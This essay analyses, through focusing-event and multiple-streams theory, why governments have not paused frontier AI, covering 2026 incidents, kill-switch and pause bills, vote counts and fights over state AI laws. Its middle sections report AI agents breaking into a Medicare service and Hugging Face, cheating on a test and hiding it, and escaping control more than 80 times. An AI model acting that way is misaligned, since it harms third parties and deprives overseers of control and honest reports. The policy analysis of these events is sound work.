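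Visible victims matter because journalists give the most coverage to events with vivid pictures and people to sympathise with, as Birkland (2019) explains in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*. A clear cause lets campaigners argue that the law they already wanted would have prevented the disaster. When the cause is unclear, people can blame different things, as Americans did after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, when they blamed guns, video games, lax parents and school funding. Congress settled on harsher penalties for school shooters and money for school security, which were among the few responses it could easily legislate.

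Public attention also tends to fade before the law changes. Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that the public discovers a problem with alarm, then realizes how much solving it would require and loses interest. Opponents of a new law can therefore win by delaying it. Several events close together are more likely to bring change than a single event, which people can dismiss as a fluke.

The thalidomide disaster quickly led to strict drug rules in the United States. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The US drug regulator had not approved it, largely because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data. American newspapers told her story in July 1962, and by October Congress had passed a law requiring companies to prove a drug worked before selling it. Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent years on a drug bill, so Congress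 had a text to work from. The law is somewhat like a conditional pause, because a new drug stays off the market until its maker produces the evidence.

Two later accidents show that other factors matter more than the number of deaths. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, and television showed birds and beaches covered in it. Public anger ended what Birkland's publisher calls a "fourteen-year logjam" in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted down. Neither accident killed anyone at the time, but the meltdown left no visible damage, and the nuclear industry could present it as a success because the backup systems had worked. Nuclear power was also already a polarised subject. Birkland cites research that found the industry had almost no prospects by 1974, although many people believe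 the accident ended the building of nuclear plants in America.

### How the incidents of 2026 compare

In June 2026, OpenAI was training an experimental model on a task that involved finding how much public money the Australian state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. When the model could not find the figures, it broke into a statistics service run by Medicare, the public health insurer, and downloaded internal files and login details. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, a Czech report, reports OpenAI's statement that the model did not reach patient records. The company apologised on 28 September and admitted it should have told the authorities sooner. By early October it had listed five Australian institutions whose websites its models had entered without permission.

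The best-known incident came in July, when OpenAI started about 10,000 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to test their cybersecurity skills. Around 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, told senators in September that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hugging Face found that the attackers had opened five customer datasets but not affected its other models and apps, according to the Vietnamese report *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (SGGP, 2026).

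On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly set-up cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The table scores these incidents alongside the three older cases on the features that Birkland's work suggests are important. The scores are rough judgements.

| Event | Harm | Visibility | Victims | Clarity of cause |
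|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Very high | High, with photographs of disabled children | Thousands of children | High |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | High | High, with pictures of oiled wildlife | Wildlife and local communities | High |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Low | Low, with no visible damage | No known deaths | Disputed |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Low | Low, since the public learned of it months later | A public agency, but no patients according to OpenAI | Fairly high |
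| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Low | Medium, with wide coverage but little to photograph | One company and the owners of five datasets | High for who did it, disputed for why |
| Anthropic's breaches, disclosed from July 2026 | Low | Low | Four organisations at most | High |

All three AI cases look more like Three Mile Island than the Exxon Valdez. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack on his company "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But few people outside the industry had heard of Hugging Face, and none of them lost anything.

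The cause is also disputed, as it was after the meltdown. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth before safety. OpenAI's spokesman says every major laboratory has found the same problem. OpenAI's own explanation gives more support to rules for the whole industry than Bonta's does, since the remedy for a fault in one company's culture is to punish that company.

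If several incidents together have more effect than one, these may have had less effect because the public did not hear about most of them. According to the lawsuit, as reported by SGGP, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of those cases public. Many of the cases may have been trivial. They were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

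### What governments did next

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. But the bill might not apply to the attack that prompted it, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside "structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill was still in committee in late November.

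In September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Solender and Curi's *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Other lawmakers separately demanded information, ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley invited Sam Altman to a hearing on 30 September, but Altman declined. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators that "these are our warning shots".

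That same day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it should not count as a response to the attack.

The White House produced its accord on 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between the parties on a Senate safety bill had stalled by that morning. According to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*, Trump signed the one-page document with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

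Each company promised four things:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest

The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement also does not create a government auditor or say how anyone should test a model. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

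The administration later added some deadlines. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force, which told laboratories to report incidents, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Meeting these deadlines is also voluntary, and the accord does not require anyone to stop training.

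California went further when Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by both of the OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and Bonta mainly wants an order that would make OpenAI change its practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order to stop risky tests until OpenAI had better safeguards would be closer to a compulsory pause than anything the federal government has done. No court has ruled on the case yet.

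### What the companies stopped themselves

The companies halted more work than any government ordered them to. According to SMARTmania, by late September OpenAI had suspended all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, and said it would resume once it had stricter safeguards. Anthropic said in August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

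These decisions weaken the claim that the incidents were too minor to justify stopping anything. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the most about what had happened, and they gave up valuable research time in response. They also had other reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits, and each could set its own conditions for starting again.

The voluntary pauses may also have made government action less likely. A politician who sees a company stop, publish a report and tighten its controls can conclude that the system works, much as the nuclear industry argued after Three Mile Island. Trump drew that conclusion on the day of the accord, when he told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

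### Whether the incidents were too small

People who hold this view can say that the theory predicted this. The incidents hurt nobody and produced no footage for television, so they led only to hearings and promises. The Hugging Face attack, the most dramatic of them, also drew a stronger response in Washington than Anthropic's breaches, although the known harm was small in each case. It is also still early, because Birkland looks for an event's effects over the following two years, which for Hugging Face means until July 2028. The Oil Pollution Act became law about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill.

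Congress has also kept working on the subject. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft and would let a federal testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. According to Lau and colleagues, more than two dozen House members have formed an AI safety caucus that plans to investigate future incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

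This defence would work for almost any event, because a crisis can be called big enough if governments act and too small if they don't. Birkland concedes the problem when he calls his theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it can identify a focusing event only afterwards, from its effects. The theory is also mainly about attention, and he warns that an event may change no policy at all. The incidents of 2026 did attract attention, so they fit the theory fairly well, but they provide no evidence that a bigger event would bring a pause.

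Saying beforehand what would count against the claim makes it testable. Suppose a frontier model, acting by itself or for an attacker, kills dozens of people or cuts off power, water or hospital care in a large city for several days. The public learns of it within a week, and investigators and the developer agree that the model was a main cause. If two years later no government with frontier developers had halted any training or gained the legal power to do so, the lack of a crisis would no longer be a good explanation for inaction. A pause without any such disaster would also count against the view, because it would show that governments didn't need one to act.

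The evidence already counts against this view for rules milder than a pause. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, and California and Colorado passed AI laws, all without an AI disaster. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI the day after the November midterms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. The election seems to have given her an opportunity that a crisis might also have provided.

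School shootings suggest that even a disaster may not lead governments to act. They are sudden and have visible victims, yet DeLeo and colleagues note that they do not often change policy. Each side of the gun debate uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. AI divides the parties less than guns do, so an AI disaster might have more effect, but that could change if the parties blamed the disaster on different things.

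### What a crisis would lead to

A crisis tends to favour proposals that are already prepared. Congress passed the Patriot Act, much of which conservatives had wanted for years, within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Birkland points out that this was long before the official commission had worked out how the attacks succeeded. After an AI disaster, supporters of a pause would have the Sanders–Casar bill ready. They would also have a new group, Irreplaceable, which has launched a campaign of at least $1 million to halt all frontier development, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. But they would compete with people who wanted audits, liability laws or a kill switch.

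The kind of disaster would matter as much as its size. In November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its testers information that could help plan terrorist attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the tests, said it was "a question of when – not if" someone would use AI in a major attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). Such an attack would be a strong argument for better safeguards on existing chatbots but a weaker one for halting the training of new ones, because the models that helped the attacker would already be on sale.

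A crisis could even make governments speed up. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, frightened American politicians spent far more on rockets and science. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), Trump has given the Super Intelligence Force, run by US intelligence head Jay Clayton, the task of keeping America ahead of the world. If Chinese agents had attacked Hugging Face, a body like that would probably have asked for more powerful American models to defend against them.

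Senators were already arguing about this at the September hearing, even though the agents were American. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that controls its internet so tightly would let rogue agents operate freely. Both sides could cite the attack. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later advised companies to rely on Western models for cybersecurity. But when Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face finished the analysis with an open model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai.

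## The view that problem, proposal and political opening have not coincided

On this view, governments have not paused AI because they have never had an urgent problem, a usable proposal and willing politicians at the same time. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Congress had no bill to pause AI development. By late September it had one, but the House had no more working weeks before the midterms. A more sympathetic Congress meets in January 2027, almost six months after the attack.

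This view is based on multiple-streams analysis, which John Kingdon set out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) after 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that different people worked on problems, proposals and elections, mostly without waiting for one another, and that policy changed when their work happened to fit together. Politicians rarely noticed a problem, compared the solutions and chose the best one.

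### How the streams join

Kingdon's problem stream consists of the conditions people think government should act on. Officials learn of them from statistics, disasters and complaints about existing programmes. Many bad conditions never enter the stream because people put up with them.

In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and argue over them, often for years before any politician is interested. Most proposals disappear. Kingdon found that those that survived were technically feasible, meaning officials could carry them out and they would work as intended. They also fitted the specialists' values and had a tolerable cost.

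The politics stream covers the public mood, pressure from organised groups, and changes in who holds office. A policy window is the short period in which someone can join a problem, a proposal and favourable politics. Kingdon called the person who does this a policy entrepreneur. Windows can open on schedule, as with elections, or without warning, as with disasters. They close when attention moves on or when politicians believe they have dealt with the problem. The White House accord may have led some to believe this in September.

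If the streams were independent, the share of the time in which all of them were ready would be

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where each p is the share of the time in which one stream is ready. If each were ready 30% of the time, all would be ready together only 2.7% of the time, or about three weeks in a two-year Congress. The 30% is invented, but it shows how a popular policy could fail for years without any single obstacle being very strong. In practice the streams influence one another. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, so a problem can quickly bring out a proposal.

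Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff (2023) tested part of this theory by working with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI. Stories and expert information were about equally good at getting legislators to engage with the material. This suggests that a policy entrepreneur can win attention without technical expertise, but legislators who open a link may still not vote for a bill.

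### Three moments compared

The table applies Kingdon's theory to the three best opportunities for a pause so far. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Moment | Problem | Proposal | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–November 2023, from the pause letter to the Bletchley summit | Partly ready: prominent warnings, but no alarming incident | Missing: a demand for a pause, but no bill | Missing: leaders wanted talks and testing |
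| September 2026 | Ready: the summer's incidents and warnings from the companies | Partly ready: many rival bills, with the pause bill arriving late in the month | Missing: a recess, and opposition from Trump and the Speaker |
| The Congress that meets in January 2027 | Ready, if attention lasts | Partly ready: several drafts, but no agreement on one | Partly ready: Democrats control both houses, but Trump keeps his veto |

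The 2023 letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Its signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The pause was to cover systems more powerful than GPT-4, but OpenAI had not published how much computing power it used to train that model, so outsiders could not tell which training runs should stop. The Future of Life Institute followed the letter with a policy paper that recommended audits, liability rules and controls on computing power, but no legislature had the text of a pause to vote on.

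The main political opening that year came in Britain, where Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The summit began more than seven months after the letter, so a six-month pause begun when it was published would already have ended. The 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, declared with the European Union that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. But Sunak had said a week before the summit that he would not rush to regulate. He and President Biden set up institutes to test models, a proposal that was ready and that the companies accepted.

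By September 2026 the problem was much harder to ignore. Dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting AI proposals, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on the subject. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reported that ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up AI bills.

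The House had only the week of 14 September to act before a break that lasted until after the midterms, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June that many Democrats would rather wait until after the election, when they might get more of the credit. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, answered "It's June" when a reporter asked whether Congress could still pass an AI law in 2026.

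Senators tried to legislate on AI safety but could not agree. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that there were three competing bills and that senators expected none of them to advance. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, reported that lawmakers disagreed even within their own parties.

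On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance a bill requiring any company that sells an advanced model to install a kill switch, which the company would control. A single objection defeats such a request, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study superintelligence, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

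Kennedy had already told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill before the midterms "would be impossible" (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). He thought it would probably also be impossible in the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

The recess probably made little difference to the chances of a pause, because Trump and Speaker Johnson would have opposed one even if the House had stayed in Washington all autumn. It may have hurt the milder bills more, but Kennedy's bill, one of the mildest, failed while the Senate was in session.

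### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to The Standard, the Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, both under Republican control. Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. No known sponsor of the bill is a Republican.

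During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune systems that meet the House version's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or deploy any not already released. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules. Developers would then need a federal charter and would have to let regulators inspect their systems and premises and speak to their staff, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.

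People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders says he based on laws against unlawfully building nuclear weapons. Others could be barred from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government to be destroyed.

The bill's computing-power threshold is fairly feasible technically, since the European Union already uses the same one. The superintelligence ban is harder to apply, which the sponsors seem to have recognized. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered AI that could "match or exceed" people in a broad range of tasks, which some people would say today's models already do. Their later announcement, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds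 people in most areas.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but the Government Accountability Office has since found that ChatGPT and its main rivals could help plan terrorist attacks. A strict regulator might therefore decide that products already on sale have these characteristics.

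Ending the pause could be another problem. The president would presumably nominate the new department's secretary, so a president who disliked the pause could choose someone who would quickly write weak rules. A hostile Senate could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm anyone. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013.

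Even specialists who share Sanders' fears disagree about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Some employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Republicans who might accept a halt may still object to a new cabinet department, since in 2025 their party's president ordered his administration to start closing the Department of Education.

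The bill is easiest to attack for what it would give up. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, argued that a ban would sacrifice medical advances, scientific progress and lower costs for families (ITIF (2026)). Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he shares the hope for medical breakthroughs. But the bill would make American companies pause before any other country had agreed to. It directs the new department to help seek international agreements but does not make the pause depend on one, and Casar acknowledges that some people oppose the bill for that reason.

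Sanders is the bill's policy entrepreneur. He had already proposed halting new data centres and taxing the shares of AI companies. In September he arranged a private briefing for other lawmakers and attended an AI conference alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. He also wants the ban to be an issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Axios concluded that even if the bill did not pass, it showed he believed there was an audience for much tougher AI policy. Kingdon would see Sanders's efforts as preparing people for an idea long before it can pass.

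### Bills with support from both parties

The milder bills have made more progress in winning sponsors from both parties. Most would let companies continue development unless something went wrong.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Power to stop development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits and risk assessments by licensed independent organisations | Yes, for a company that creates an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
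| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers keep a way to shut down advanced systems | Yes, by order in an emergency |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) | Have a federal standards body write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Require federal testing of advanced models, with fines of at least $1 million a day | It could keep a model off the market |

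The Frontier Act would come closest to making a pause possible, because it would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development without another vote in Congress. But the secretary works for the president, so until January 2029 Trump would in effect decide whether to use that power.

Support from both parties has not been enough so far. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, and only one of the committee's 28 members has cosponsored it, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. In early December 2026, lawmakers still had not agreed on the main ideas for a law, whether it should override state rules, or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI, WPXI reports. An earlier Senate group held nine forums on AI in 2023 and produced a road map the next year, but Congress passed no law on frontier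 models as a result.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats build on the legislative framework from March in which the White House asked Congress to protect children, contain electricity costs and respect copyright. Trump would find such a law easier to sign, but it would do almost nothing about the dangers a pause is supposed to address.

### Counting votes in the new Congress

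Bills expire when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce theirs again in January 2027. Democrats will then have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). The table shows how many Republicans a bill would need at each stage if every Democrat supported it and every member voted.

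| Stage | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a committee | A majority of its members | A majority | None |
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The change in committee control matters because chairs decide which bills get hearings and votes, and under Republican chairs the Sanders–Casar bill got neither. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. But Democratic leaders have other priorities. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, said after the election that the new majority would focus on "affordability and accountability", according to Reuters' *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*.

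Not all Democrats want a pause either. Fetterman has rejected a halt to new data centres, and every Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans needed. Democrats could avoid the 60-vote requirement with a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules bar provisions from these bills if their effect on the budget is only incidental, and this would almost certainly exclude a pause.

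The veto is the hardest obstacle. An override would need votes from about 18% of House Republicans and a quarter of Senate Republicans, and Congress has overridden only about 7% of the vetoes it could vote on. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode one of those vetoes, on the annual defence bill, in January 2021. Supporters of AI rules could therefore try to attach them to a bill that Republicans also need, although a pause would make even a defence bill much harder to pass.

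Democrats last took both houses of Congress under a Republican president in January 2007, and within about two weeks the House passed six bills they had promised. The bill to let Medicare negotiate drug prices got 55 votes in the Senate, five too few to end debate. President Bush vetoed the bill on stem cell research. But a higher minimum wage became law in May, after Democrats attached it to a bill that funded the war in Iraq.

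Trump threatened before the midterms to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, but AI is one of the few subjects on which both parties want new laws (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Trump has also said he favours kill switches. Sanders is surprisingly hopeful about Trump because "he changes his mind every day", as he told McQue (2026) in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*. Trump therefore seems much less certain to veto a kill switch law than a pause.

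Events may raise concern about AI before Congress is ready to act. Giella reports that outages affecting Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN added to worries about AI in November, although the administration says they were unconnected. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for many new bills on AI and data centres. These plans show plenty of interest, but if Democrats introduce dozens of bills without choosing among them, the new Congress could repeat what happened in September.

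### Governments with fewer veto points

A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop a bill. George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy gets harder to change as more people or bodies have to agree. If veto points were the main obstacle to a pause, a pause should have been much easier to adopt in Britain than in the United States. A British prime minister with a Commons majority can usually pass a bill, and the House of Lords can delay most bills for only about a year.

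The same system makes it hard to pass anything the government does not want. Ministers control most of the Commons' time, and bills from ordinary members normally get only 13 Fridays a session. So the more than 70 lawmakers who asked for a ban on superintelligence could not force a vote on it. In Britain the politics stream depends mostly on what the government decides, and Burnham has decided to seek an international agreement instead.

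The European Union has more veto points than Britain. The Commission has to propose a law, Parliament has to pass it, and normally at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population, have to agree. Yet the Union has passed binding rules for large models and Britain has not. China's leaders face no elected opposition, and they have not paused AI development either. Veto points therefore help explain why an American majority struggles to get the policy it wants, but not why governments that could act quickly choose not to.

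Kingdon's theory can fit these cases by treating a government's unwillingness as a politics stream that is not ready, but this only restates that the government did not want a pause. Explaining why requires other factors, such as fear of falling behind or dependence on AI investment.

### What it would have to predict for 2027

Critics object that multiple-streams analysis explains failures after the fact and predicts little, because analysts can infer whether the streams joined from whether the bill passed. Michael Jones and colleagues (2016) reviewed 311 studies that used the theory and found that researchers applied its concepts inconsistently. The ratings of the three moments above are also vulnerable to hindsight, since it is easy to call a stream "partly ready" once nothing has passed.

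Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer (2015) tried to make the theory more testable by separating the window for getting an issue onto the agenda from the window for deciding on it. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Nikolaos Zahariadis later proposed that a law is more likely to pass when an elected leader promotes it, when other institutions cannot easily block the majority, and when voters care about the problem. AI clearly reached the agenda in September 2026. But a pause only partly meets the condition about voters, no leader of Congress is behind it, and it lacks a majority that can get past the president.

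The theory therefore predicts no federal pause in 2027 unless Trump or many Republicans change their minds. Almost every other explanation predicts the same, so the absence of a pause will be poor evidence for this one. Milder bills offer a better test, though a fair test requires defining "ready" in advance. The proposal could count as ready once the majority leaders of both houses support the same text, and the politics could count as ready once 60 senators back it and Trump has said he would sign it. The theory will have failed if a bill meets those conditions while AI incidents are still in the news and Congress doesn't pass it before the 2028 campaign. It will also have failed if Congress passes binding rules while its leaders are still divided over the text.

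Another incident about as serious as the Hugging Face attack, say in 2027, would help distinguish this view from the view that only a crisis can force a decision. If no law passed after the first attack because it wasn't serious enough, the second should also produce only hearings and promises. If the main reason was that no agreed bill or willing majority was ready in September, the second should produce a law, provided both are in place by then.

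## Whether the public gets its way on other AI questions

A pause may be one of many AI policies that voters want and governments won't adopt, in which case whatever blocks it should block other popular AI measures too. But if the public usually gets its way on AI, the obstacle must be specific to a pause. Since 2025, politicians and voters have decided several other AI questions on which public opinion was also lopsided.

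### The fight over state AI laws

Preemption is a federal law or action that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. In the Senate, Texas Republican Ted Cruz promoted a version that tied the ban to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure.

Large technology companies had pushed for the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. But in a May 2025 poll listed in Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), nearly three in five likely voters opposed the ban, including half of Republicans.

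On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI regulation from the budget bill. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) shows that the outcome was less certain than the margin suggests. Cruz had just agreed a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have shortened the ban to five years and spared some laws protecting children and musicians. He said it would have "passed easily" if she had not backed out. Once the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the ban, and the only senator who voted to keep it opposed the whole budget bill.

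Voters also had powerful allies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the ban's opponents. These officials stood to lose some of their power, and Axios (2025) reports that Republican senators worried about their states' AI rules and internet grants. Governors would have no such reason to lobby for a pause.

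The ban's supporters tried again, hoping to attach it to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A poll that month found 57% of Americans against the idea and 19% in favour. Trump's voters opposed it by 43% to 25%.

| Date | Attempt | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Budget bill | Stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years | Removed by the Senate |
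| November 2025 | Defence bill | Block enforcement of state AI laws | Left out of the final bill |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenge state laws in court and withhold some broadband money | In force |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not law |
| June 2026 | House draft | Preempt state AI laws for three years | Not law |
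| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | Treat state laws as preempted where they conflict with federal rules | Not a statute |
| July 2026 | Frontier Act | Bar new state duties on developers in three areas, including incident reporting | Sponsors divided over a rewrite |

The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says the United States is in a race with adversaries and must not let state rules slow its companies. It also tells officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. But the draft may not override state laws on child safety or on data centres, apart from general permitting reforms. An administration determined to limit state regulation still exempted two subjects that voters care about.

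Congress has been moving away from a broad override of state AI laws. A June draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Less than two weeks later, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. Obernolte and Trahan's Frontier Act was narrower, and in November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not accepted that change.

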